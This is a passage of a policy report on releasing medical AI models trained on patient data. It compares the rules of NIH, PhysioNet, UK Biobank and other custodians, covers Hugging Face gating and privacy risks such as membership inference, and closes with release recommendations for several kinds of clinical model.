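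The draft is more helpful on hosted access. Most genetic tests read only some of a person's variants, and software can estimate the rest by comparing them with fully sequenced genomes from other people. NIH lets researchers do this on a server that holds controlled-access reference genomes. They upload their own data and get the results back in encrypted form, and the server deletes the data after seven days. The researchers never receive the reference genomes.

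NIH is considering letting approved users run similar servers if NIH or another federal agency funds or operates them, and if the users protect the servers against attacks and meet NIH's security standards. A generative model could be offered in much the same way, although NIH hasn't proposed this.

NIH (2026) published 142 comments on the draft. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to applying the proposed security standard to de-identified data. She argued that poorer institutions can't easily meet it and may be unable to share data at all. A small laboratory that wanted to host its own model for approved users could have the same problem.

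The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) asked NIH to judge data by risk instead of by fixed categories, and to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments (AMIA, 2026). AMIA also called for explicit rules on derived datasets in its full response, *NIH RFI Draft NIH Controlled Access Data Policy and GDS Policy*.

The draft was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers. NIH doesn't appear to have issued the promised guidance on generative models either. Its AI policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed none at the end of August. The temporary pause has therefore lasted about 20 months.

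### PhysioNet and the models already online

PhysioNet is less restrictive with MIMIC. Its April 2024 guideline lets researchers share models trained on MIMIC, but only through PhysioNet and under the same agreement as the source data. Clinical-T5 and the word vectors from *What's in a Note?* are available this way, and so is Me-LLaMA, the language model that reproduced passages from MIMIC notes. An approved user can download Me-LLaMA and repeat the test that showed this, whereas under NIH's rule only a collaborator could.

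PhysioNet also promotes reproducibility through its data use agreement, which requires users who publish results to put the code used to produce them in a repository open to other researchers. This requirement doesn't cover model weights.

Other models trained on MIMIC, such as Bio_ClinicalBERT and one of the TorchXRayVision classifiers, are available to anyone, mainly because they are older than the guideline. Taking them down now would achieve little, since other people and companies already have copies.

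PhysioNet also has limited power to stop new releases. Its agreement binds only the people who sign it, not Hugging Face or the people who download a model there. Signers can point out that the agreement itself doesn't mention models.

The agreement may still prohibit some open releases, because users promise not to share access to the data. Whether publishing weights breaks that promise depends on what data others can extract from them. Me-LLaMA can continue some MIMIC notes word for word, so posting it openly could reasonably count as sharing part of the data. The argument is much weaker for an X-ray classifier, from which nobody has recovered an image.

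Google released MedGemma, a gated model trained partly on MIMIC X-rays, in 2025, after the guideline, so timing doesn't explain its release as easily. The release doesn't show that Google broke a rule, because a custodian can give a company separate permission. So outsiders can't infer the rules for MIMIC from the models they find online.

*Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* questions whether data use agreements can be enforced, and by whom. Repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users, and temporarily suspending someone's access may not deter misuse. Patients in the US generally can't sue under HIPAA if a researcher breaks the rules, although some states have begun to allow such claims.

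### Sending MIMIC data to online language models

Patient data can also end up in a model's weights if a researcher pastes it into an online service that trains on its users' data. In September 2025, PhysioNet reminded users in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* that the agreement bars them from giving third parties access to the data, including by sending it to an online service.

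PhysioNet nevertheless allows some use of services that keep no data. Before using one, a researcher should check that it doesn't retain data, train on it or let staff read it. PhysioNet warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the service may still log or cache data internally. If researchers can't verify how a service handles data, they shouldn't use it. PhysioNet doesn't check or endorse any service, so researchers bear full responsibility.

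Its main advice is to run language models locally. This is a good reason for developers to publish the weights of medical models, since researchers can run a downloaded model on MIMIC without sending the notes to anyone. NIH has a similar rule for its genomic data. In March 2025, it notified users that entering controlled-access data into a public generative AI tool breaks their agreement.

### Checking exports in the United Kingdom

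British custodians increasingly keep patient data in secure research environments, like those planned for the European Health Data Space. Before a table leaves the environment, staff look for cells that describe only a few people and ask the researcher to merge or remove them, but they can't check a file of model weights this way.

GRAIMATTER, a project led from the University of Dundee, proposed a way to check trained models. In the project's green paper, Jefferson, Liley and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to say in their data application if they hope to export a model, so that the trusted research environment can plan and charge for the checks. The first consideration is the type of model, because nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines contain training records.

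For other models, some of the checks concern the model's structure. Suppose a decision tree divides emergency patients by age, sex and medication until one branch contains a single patient, a 94-year-old woman with HIV. The tree will then predict HIV with certainty for anyone who fits her description, and anyone who reads the exported file can see that the prediction is based on one person. Requiring at least ten patients in each branch prevents this, as a minimum cell size does for a table.

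Staff can also test the model by attacking it. In a worst-case test, the attacking program learns from records already marked as in or out of the training data. A model that passes is probably safe from similar attacks that use only its outputs, but one that fails may still be hard for an outsider to exploit.

The team's software, now called SACRO-ML, automates much of this. It includes versions of common models that warn researchers about risky settings. It also runs the attacks and writes a report for the staff who make the decision. One of its checks flags models with too many weights for the number of training records. Even Knolle and colleagues' small base models would probably fail that check, because they had more weights than any of the seven datasets had records. For deep learning models, the decision will therefore depend mostly on the attack results and staff judgement.

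Jefferson and colleagues also discuss hosted access, but it requires someone to pay for the server for as long as people want to use the model.

Although these tools exist, some British custodians still refuse all exports of models. Genomics England holds the genomes and health records of patients and research volunteers. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to train models inside its environment and export test statistics, but not the models. Genomics England won't approve a project that aims to train a model and then export it. Researchers can ask to bring in an outside model, so they could test a published model on Genomics England's data and report the score.

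The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which links data from long-running population studies to health and other records, is stricter still. In December 2025, it let researchers ask to bring models into its research environment, but not take them out (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, it had banned both (UK LLC, 2026). Researchers can still train models from scratch inside the environment, but they can't start from a published model or test one there. The import ban does much less for participants' privacy than the export ban, which already stops models from leaking their data outside, and it prevents the kind of outside testing that published weights make possible. UK LLC gives data security, biased results and public concern about AI as reasons for caution.

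Both organisations say their rules are under review. They may be waiting for better evidence that the checks work, because a custodian can't take back a model that leaks patient data once it has been exported.

### UK Biobank's test

UK Biobank, which holds genetic, imaging and health data on about half a million volunteers, allows researchers to release some models. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, they can share a trained model with others on whatever terms they consider reasonable, unless it might

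- retrieve all or part of a participant's data,
- generate equivalent data about individuals, whether real or synthetic, or
- otherwise give users something comparable to working with the participants' data.

UK Biobank forbids sharing a model that could do any of these things, because it treats this as giving people direct access to the data. Anything the model produces must also follow UK Biobank's rules on minimum numbers of people.

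UK Biobank's test is stricter in one respect than Europe's legal test for anonymity. A model fails if it could retrieve data at all, whereas the European test allows an insignificant chance. UK Biobank's test also rules out a generator of artificial patients, even if differential privacy ensures that the output reveals almost nothing about any real one. UK Biobank is protecting its control over access as well as participants' privacy, because researchers with a good generator might not apply for the real data.

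In another respect it is more lenient, because it doesn't mention membership inference. A classifier could pass even if it revealed that certain people had taken part in UK Biobank. That would often be harmless, since taking part reveals little about someone's health. But if the classifier had been trained only on participants with dementia, revealing that someone was in the training data would also reveal their diagnosis.

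UK Biobank lets researchers decide whether their own model passes and doesn't say how they should test it. The researchers know the model best, but they also want to publish it. Under GRAIMATTER's approach, staff decide instead.

Researchers must also return the weights to UK Biobank, which can share them with other approved users. People who are already allowed to see the data can therefore still check a model that is too risky to publish. The researchers keep ownership of the model and can continue to use it, whereas NIH requires the team to delete a generative model when the project ends.

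### The UK Biobank breach

In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that people were offering its de-identified data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. It traced three listings to projects at Chinese hospitals (UK Biobank, 2026). In two cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account to get the data. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

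Since mid-2024, UK Biobank had required nearly all researchers to use its online platform, where rules and technical controls restricted downloads of participants' data. But researchers could still download their results, and nobody screened those files. A researcher could therefore have exported a trained model without anyone checking whether it met the three-part test.

The breach also shows that credentialed release can fail when approved users share their accounts. UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved only after the data had got out, and model weights could get out in the same way.

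UK Biobank closed the platform and said it wouldn't restore access until it could check outputs. Staff will probably do this by hand at first, and an automated system is due in early 2027. The platform was supposed to reopen in stages from September, but users commenting on the chief executive's announcement (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*) were still waiting for access on 14 September. In May, UK Biobank also stopped taking new requests from researchers who wanted to work outside the platform (*Applying for a data access exemption*).

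Soon after the breach, UK Biobank planned a strict limit on the size of exported files, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The limit would make it harder to remove large amounts of data, but it is a poor way to screen models because it could block a large neural network that leaks little patient data and let through a small nearest-neighbour model that contains patients' records. If the new checks are to cover models, UK Biobank will need tests more like GRAIMATTER's.

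### The rules side by side

| Data | What may leave | Who decides | Test | When the project ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH genomic data: generative models | Nothing, except to collaborators who are also approved users | NIH | None yet; the ban covers all generative models | The team deletes the model or renews the project |
| NIH genomic data: classifiers | Unclear | NIH, if the team asks for approval | Whether the weights are a data derivative | The team deletes the model if they are |
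| MIMIC, on PhysioNet | Any model, but only to approved users through PhysioNet | PhysioNet | Whether the model derives from MIMIC | Duties to protect the data continue; shared models stay on PhysioNet |
| UK Biobank | Models that pass the test | The researcher | Whether the model could reproduce, imitate or replace participants' data | The researcher keeps the model and returns the weights |
| Genomics England | Test statistics and suitable outputs, but no models | Genomics England | Rules for ordinary outputs | The model can't leave |
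| UK LLC | No models | UK LLC | None; the ban covers all AI models | The model can't leave |

A developer who combines data from several custodians has to satisfy all of them, which may be impossible. Suppose a team trains one model on MIMIC and UK Biobank. Under PhysioNet's guideline, the team should share the weights only on PhysioNet. Under UK Biobank's rules, it must return the weights so that other UK Biobank researchers can use them, including some who have never signed PhysioNet's agreement. The team would need one custodian to make an exception, and it should ask before training the model, because separating the two sources afterwards would probably require retraining.

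## How openly should a given model be released?

When the law and the data custodians leave the choice to the developer, the developer has to weigh what outsiders would gain from a model's weights against what they could learn about the patients in its training data. Advocates of openness mostly write about the hospitals and researchers who need the model, while advocates of restriction mostly write about those patients, so the two sides often don't address each other's arguments.

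### The case for open release

One argument for open release is that outsiders can find a model's faults only if they can run it. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a paper on eye care, argues that other teams need code and weights to replicate a result or test a model for bias. It praises RETFound, a public model of retinal images, because other groups can adapt it to new diseases. But a medical model inherits much of its bias from a general model whose training data is usually secret, as *MeditronFO* points out, so an auditor with only the weights can detect a bias without being able to trace its cause.

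Open release also lets people use a model without first qualifying for access. A small clinic without a research office may struggle to get PhysioNet credentials, and it may also be unable to train its own model.

Supporters also point to local use. When a hospital runs a model on its own computers, the records it enters never leave the building, which protects those patients. But local use does not protect the patients in the training data, so *OpenMedEval*, a comparison of 172 public language models, goes too far in arguing that it eliminates concerns about data privacy. Local use also doesn't require a public release, because hospitals can download the weights under a credentialed one.

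Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert (2024), in *The path forward for large language models in medicine is open*, add that companies building medical tools need to control the safety and quality of the models in those tools. According to *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Riedemann and colleagues see open models as the most viable route to approval as a medical device. A company does need a model that won't change without its agreement, but it could get one through a private contract with the developer. The argument for open models is strongest for small firms and hospitals that no developer would bother to negotiate with.

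### The case for restriction

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against publishing the weights of the most capable general AI systems, because their developers would lose control over how people use them. It proposes leaving weaker models open. But a developer who publishes the weights of a small clinical model also loses control over how people use it, and anyone can then test it for patient data as often as they like.

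Tonekaboni and colleagues would base access controls on how much an attacker needs to know. They want stricter access if anyone can trigger a leak without knowing anything about a patient than if the attack requires information found only inside a hospital. Knolle and colleagues recommend that developers protect vulnerable models with verifiable measures such as differential privacy, strict access controls or both.

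Many patients also never agreed to have their data used to train publicly released models. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a review, warns that developers who pool slides from many institutions may have incomplete records of where the slides came from and what the patients consented to. Ethics boards already let researchers use de-identified records without consent when the risk is low, but this justifies research under a data use agreement better than it justifies releasing weights publicly. The boards that waived consent for MIMIC did so for data with conditions on access, and those conditions don't carry over to an open model trained on that data.

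Openness could also harm the people it is meant to help. Knolle and colleagues found that underrepresented groups often face the highest risk of exposure, and they worry that these groups will trust medical AI less and contribute less data, which would make later models work even less well for them. The study didn't measure trust, so this is a hypothesis, but it means that a developer can't count wider access purely as a gain for minority patients.

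### What each level lets people do

| Access | A validator can | An attacker can | After a problem, the developer can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Test, adapt and audit the model without asking | Test it without limit, use gradients, strip out safeguards and pass on copies | Post a notice and stop new downloads from the original page |
| Gated | Do the same after filling in a form | Do the same, perhaps under a false name | Also contact known users and block their accounts |
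| Credentialed | Do the same after training and approval | Do the same, but only under a checked identity and a signed agreement | Also report a user to their institution and end their access to the data |
| Hosted | Score any records they are allowed to send, if the operator keeps the version available | Send queries within the operator's limits, without seeing the weights | Change the model, restrict it or switch it off |

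Hosted access can also allow some adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists services that let customers fine-tune a model they can't download. To use one, a hospital would have to upload its patients' records, which its own rules may forbid.

For classifiers, hosting offers less privacy than the table may suggest. Knolle and colleagues point out that an operator would struggle to spot their attack on the two public X-ray models, because the 500 comparison X-rays were among those they were testing. An attacker targeting one patient would look much like a hospital checking the model on 501 patients, and an operator who blocked one would probably block the other. Hiding the model's probabilities would hinder validators as well as attackers, because validators need them to check whether about 90% of patients given a 90% risk have the predicted condition.

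If knowing that a patient was in a classifier's training data could reveal their diagnosis, the developer should worry more about who gets access to the model than about whether the weights leave the server. Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights is more useful for models that write text, because the operator can watch for repeated attempts to extract patient notes from the training data and block replies that copy them.

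### What a gate on Hugging Face checks

A developer on Hugging Face can require visitors to log in and share their username and email address before downloading a model. By default, the site approves requests automatically, but the developer can choose to review each one manually, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. The form can also ask for an employer, country or intended use, but visitors fill in the answers themselves, so any checking is up to the developer. Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene in approval decisions, according to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*.

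Some developers want little more than a record that users accepted their terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) introduces general-purpose models whose gate records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The Apache 2.0 licence lets users redistribute the weights, so later recipients may never be asked to agree to the policy.

The developer can download a list of users with their names, email addresses and request times, and can block any of them later. Blocking stops new downloads but does not affect files a user already has. Hugging Face can also refuse visitors whose IP addresses are in EU countries, but a VPN can disguise a visitor's address.

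Organisations can put several models behind a single access request. Approval then covers every model in the group, including any added later, as Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains. A hospital that uses this feature should keep its riskier models out of the group, or people it approved for a harmless model may get those too.

Stanford requires more from users who want to download StanfordShahLab's *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, a model of structured health records. They must accept a credentialed health data licence and supply a link proving that they have completed a course on research with human data. PhysioNet requires the same course. The team that released CLMBR-T-base, the Stanford model tested in Toronto, also required registration and approval. The team acknowledged that it had no solid theoretical guarantee of privacy, and it manually checked the text in the model's vocabulary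 for identifying details.

These gates resemble a credentialed release, but most of the patients gpt-base-2048-clmbr could expose are people whose records its users have no right to read. Its licence is named after EHRSHOT, a dataset of 6,739 Stanford patients that outside researchers can apply to use, whereas the model was trained on the records of 2.57 million. By contrast, *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) limits its model's weights to researchers who hold the same data licences as the developers. gpt-base-2048-clmbr can also generate future patient histories, and StanfordShahLab hasn't tested how well it does so.

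The Stanford page also lists a Creative Commons licence that lets people share copies for non-commercial purposes. That fits poorly with a gate that checks each user's training. Developers who don't want recipients to pass on the weights should make sure every licence on the page forbids it.

### Copies and descendants

Bio_ClinicalBERT shows how far an open model can spread. A record of the model by the security company Endor Labs, *emilyalsentzer/Bio_ClinicalBERT*, lists about 2.2 million downloads and 100 public applications that use it. Probably far fewer people have downloaded it, since software often fetches the same files again. DeepInfra has also offered the model on its own servers, where people could query it without visiting the original page.

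Others have trained Bio_ClinicalBERT further and published the result. The page for npark95's *finetuned_BioClinicalBERT* lists its training dataset as "None", and the sections on data and intended uses contain only "More information needed". The training log shows 24 steps per pass through the data, with eight examples per step, so the developer used at most 192 examples, but readers can't tell from the page whether they came from patients.

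The name of another descendant, *biobert_model*, suggests that it is based on BioBERT, which was trained on published papers. Users can learn only from the description that its starting weights came from training on hospital notes.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. About a third of all models had no model card. Descendants tended to have shorter cards than their parents and more permissive licences, which sometimes breached the parent's terms. If a clinical model's licence bans re-identifying patients, that ban may therefore be missing from a descendant two generations later.

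Gating a model doesn't prevent this either. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user asks how to speed up a request for access to some of Meta's gated models. The reply suggests downloading an ungated copy that someone else has uploaded.

### What a takedown or licence can still achieve

Removing Bio_ClinicalBERT from its page would still stop most casual new use and break some existing applications, because much software fetches the model from there. Anyone could find exact copies elsewhere by comparing hashes and ask the sites to remove them, but this method would miss models derived from it. Hospitals and companies might delete their copies if the developer asked, but someone trying to extract patient data would not.

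The developer would have little legal power to make users delete their copies. The emilyalsentzer page has carried an MIT licence file since February 2022, and that licence gives the developer no right to recall the model. A stricter licence could forbid re-identification and redistribution, and require users to delete old versions on request. The developer could take action against a company that broke those terms. But people who got the weights from someone else may never have accepted them, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

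*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that checks before an open release matter more because the release is irreversible. Releasing in stages also makes sense, because a developer who is unsure can start with credentialed access and open the model after a year of testing, but can't release it openly and then restrict it.

### Who answers for clinical use?

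Several applications on Endor Labs' list have names such as "clinical-triage-classifier" and "ai-gp-doctor", but the names aren't evidence that anyone uses the applications on patients. If someone did, responsibility would normally fall on whoever turned the model into a medical tool, not on the researchers who published Bio_ClinicalBERT.

In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, though the law exempts some tools that support doctors' decisions. Publishing weights for research doesn't usually make someone a device manufacturer, but selling a diagnostic product built on them does. The US device regulator's guidance, FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, warns that a manufacturer using such software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety and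 performance. The same reasoning applies to downloaded weights. If a hospital uses them without a manufacturer, the blame for any harm falls on the hospital and its doctors alone.

In the EU, a medical device's manufacturer is the company that markets it under its own name, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body. A hospital can make a device for its own patients without that approval, but it must show that no equivalent product on the market meets their needs, document how it made the device and keep it in-house. A hospital that adapted Bio_ClinicalBERT for triage and passed the tool to another hospital would lose this exemption.

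A research-only label, like the one on the Stanford model, helps show that the developer didn't intend clinical use, but it won't help much if the developer also advertises the model for diagnosing patients.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from many of its rules, but not if someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that clinical AI is high-risk when it is a medical device that needs independent approval, or a safety component of one. A company that builds a diagnostic product from open weights will therefore have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight once those requirements start to apply to medical devices.

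The EU AI Act excuses developers of open general-purpose models from some technical documentation, unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. A licence that allows only research use generally doesn't count as open source. Data protection law applies whatever the licence. The Act sets no limit on memorisation or membership inference, so a model that complies with it can still leak patient data.

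### A chest X-ray classifier from a large, mixed population

A hospital might train a classifier on 200,000 X-rays from all kinds of patients, with no outside custodian restricting the model's release. It should publish the weights openly, provided it first audits the risk to each patient, including from attacks that use the weights. Open release would let other hospitals check the model on their own patients and scanners, and an attacker who worked out that a patient's X-ray was in the training data would usually learn only that the patient had been to that hospital.

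Others have been more cautious. *Medical AI Research Foundations* describes its collection as open-source, but it offers chest X-ray and pathology models on PhysioNet under credentialed access.

The hospital should change its mind if researchers recover recognisable images from a similar classifier, or if the audit finds highly exposed patients whose presence in the training data reveals something sensitive, for example because some of the X-rays came from a tuberculosis clinic. Retraining without that clinic's X-rays might be enough, but the hospital would need to repeat the audit.

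### A classifier from a small rare-disease cohort

Now suppose a specialist centre has trained a model on routine blood tests from 300 patients to predict whose rare inherited disease will get worse within a year. Everyone in the training data has the disease, so anyone who learns that a person's data was used also learns their diagnosis. If one patient in ten were highly exposed, as in Knolle and colleagues' worst case, that would be 30 people.

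The centre should choose a credentialed release, limited to researchers who are already allowed to see the cohort's records. These researchers could test and adapt the model at their own hospitals. A hosted service open to the public would be worse, because an insurer or employer with a person's blood test results could run the attack through ordinary queries.

Differential privacy for each patient could justify open release if the model stayed accurate at an ε of about 1, but results on small datasets make that unlikely. The centre could also ask the patients for permission, which is practical with 300 people, as long as it explains that nobody can recall released copies. Open release would also be safer if the blood tests themselves already showed the disease. If there were evidence that approved users were sharing accounts, as some did at UK Biobank, the centre should instead keep the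 model in a secure research environment and let validators bring their data to it.

### A language model trained on identifiable notes

A group of family practices with a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues built shouldn't release the weights, even to credentialed users, because nobody outside the practices has approval to read notes with names in them. The practices could host the model for their own staff, with logs and filters, but it might still put one patient's name into another's record, as in Tonekaboni and colleagues' autocomplete scenario.

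A better plan is to replace the identifying details in the notes and train again from the original general model, because continuing from the existing weights could leave much of the memorised text in place. Replacing these details barely reduced the Swedish models' performance.

The practices could then consider a credentialed release if prompts with appointment details revealed no more about patients in the training data than about similar patients outside it. The test should count paraphrases as well as copied text, and check whether the model exposes any patients through an unusual illness. An open release would need stronger evidence than a set of failed attacks, ideally a patient-level differential privacy guarantee with a small ε.

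### A student model trained only on shareable text

Finally, suppose a hospital trains a private teacher model on its cancer notes, uses it to label published case reports whose licences allow reuse, and then trains a student classifier on the labelled reports. Releasing this student openly is reasonable, because a few labels per report can carry little information from the private notes. This reasoning doesn't apply to Kehl and colleagues' student models, because they learned from MIMIC notes.

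Before publishing the student model, the hospital should check whether an attack on it can identify patients in the teacher's training data. If an attack can, the hospital should add noise to the labels, as PATE does, or restrict access.

The choice also depends on whether the student model's training text can be shared. If the teacher model generated that text as well as labelling it, it could have reproduced passages from patients' notes. The hospital would then have to test whether patient text can be extracted from the student, and should treat the student like any other model trained on those notes.
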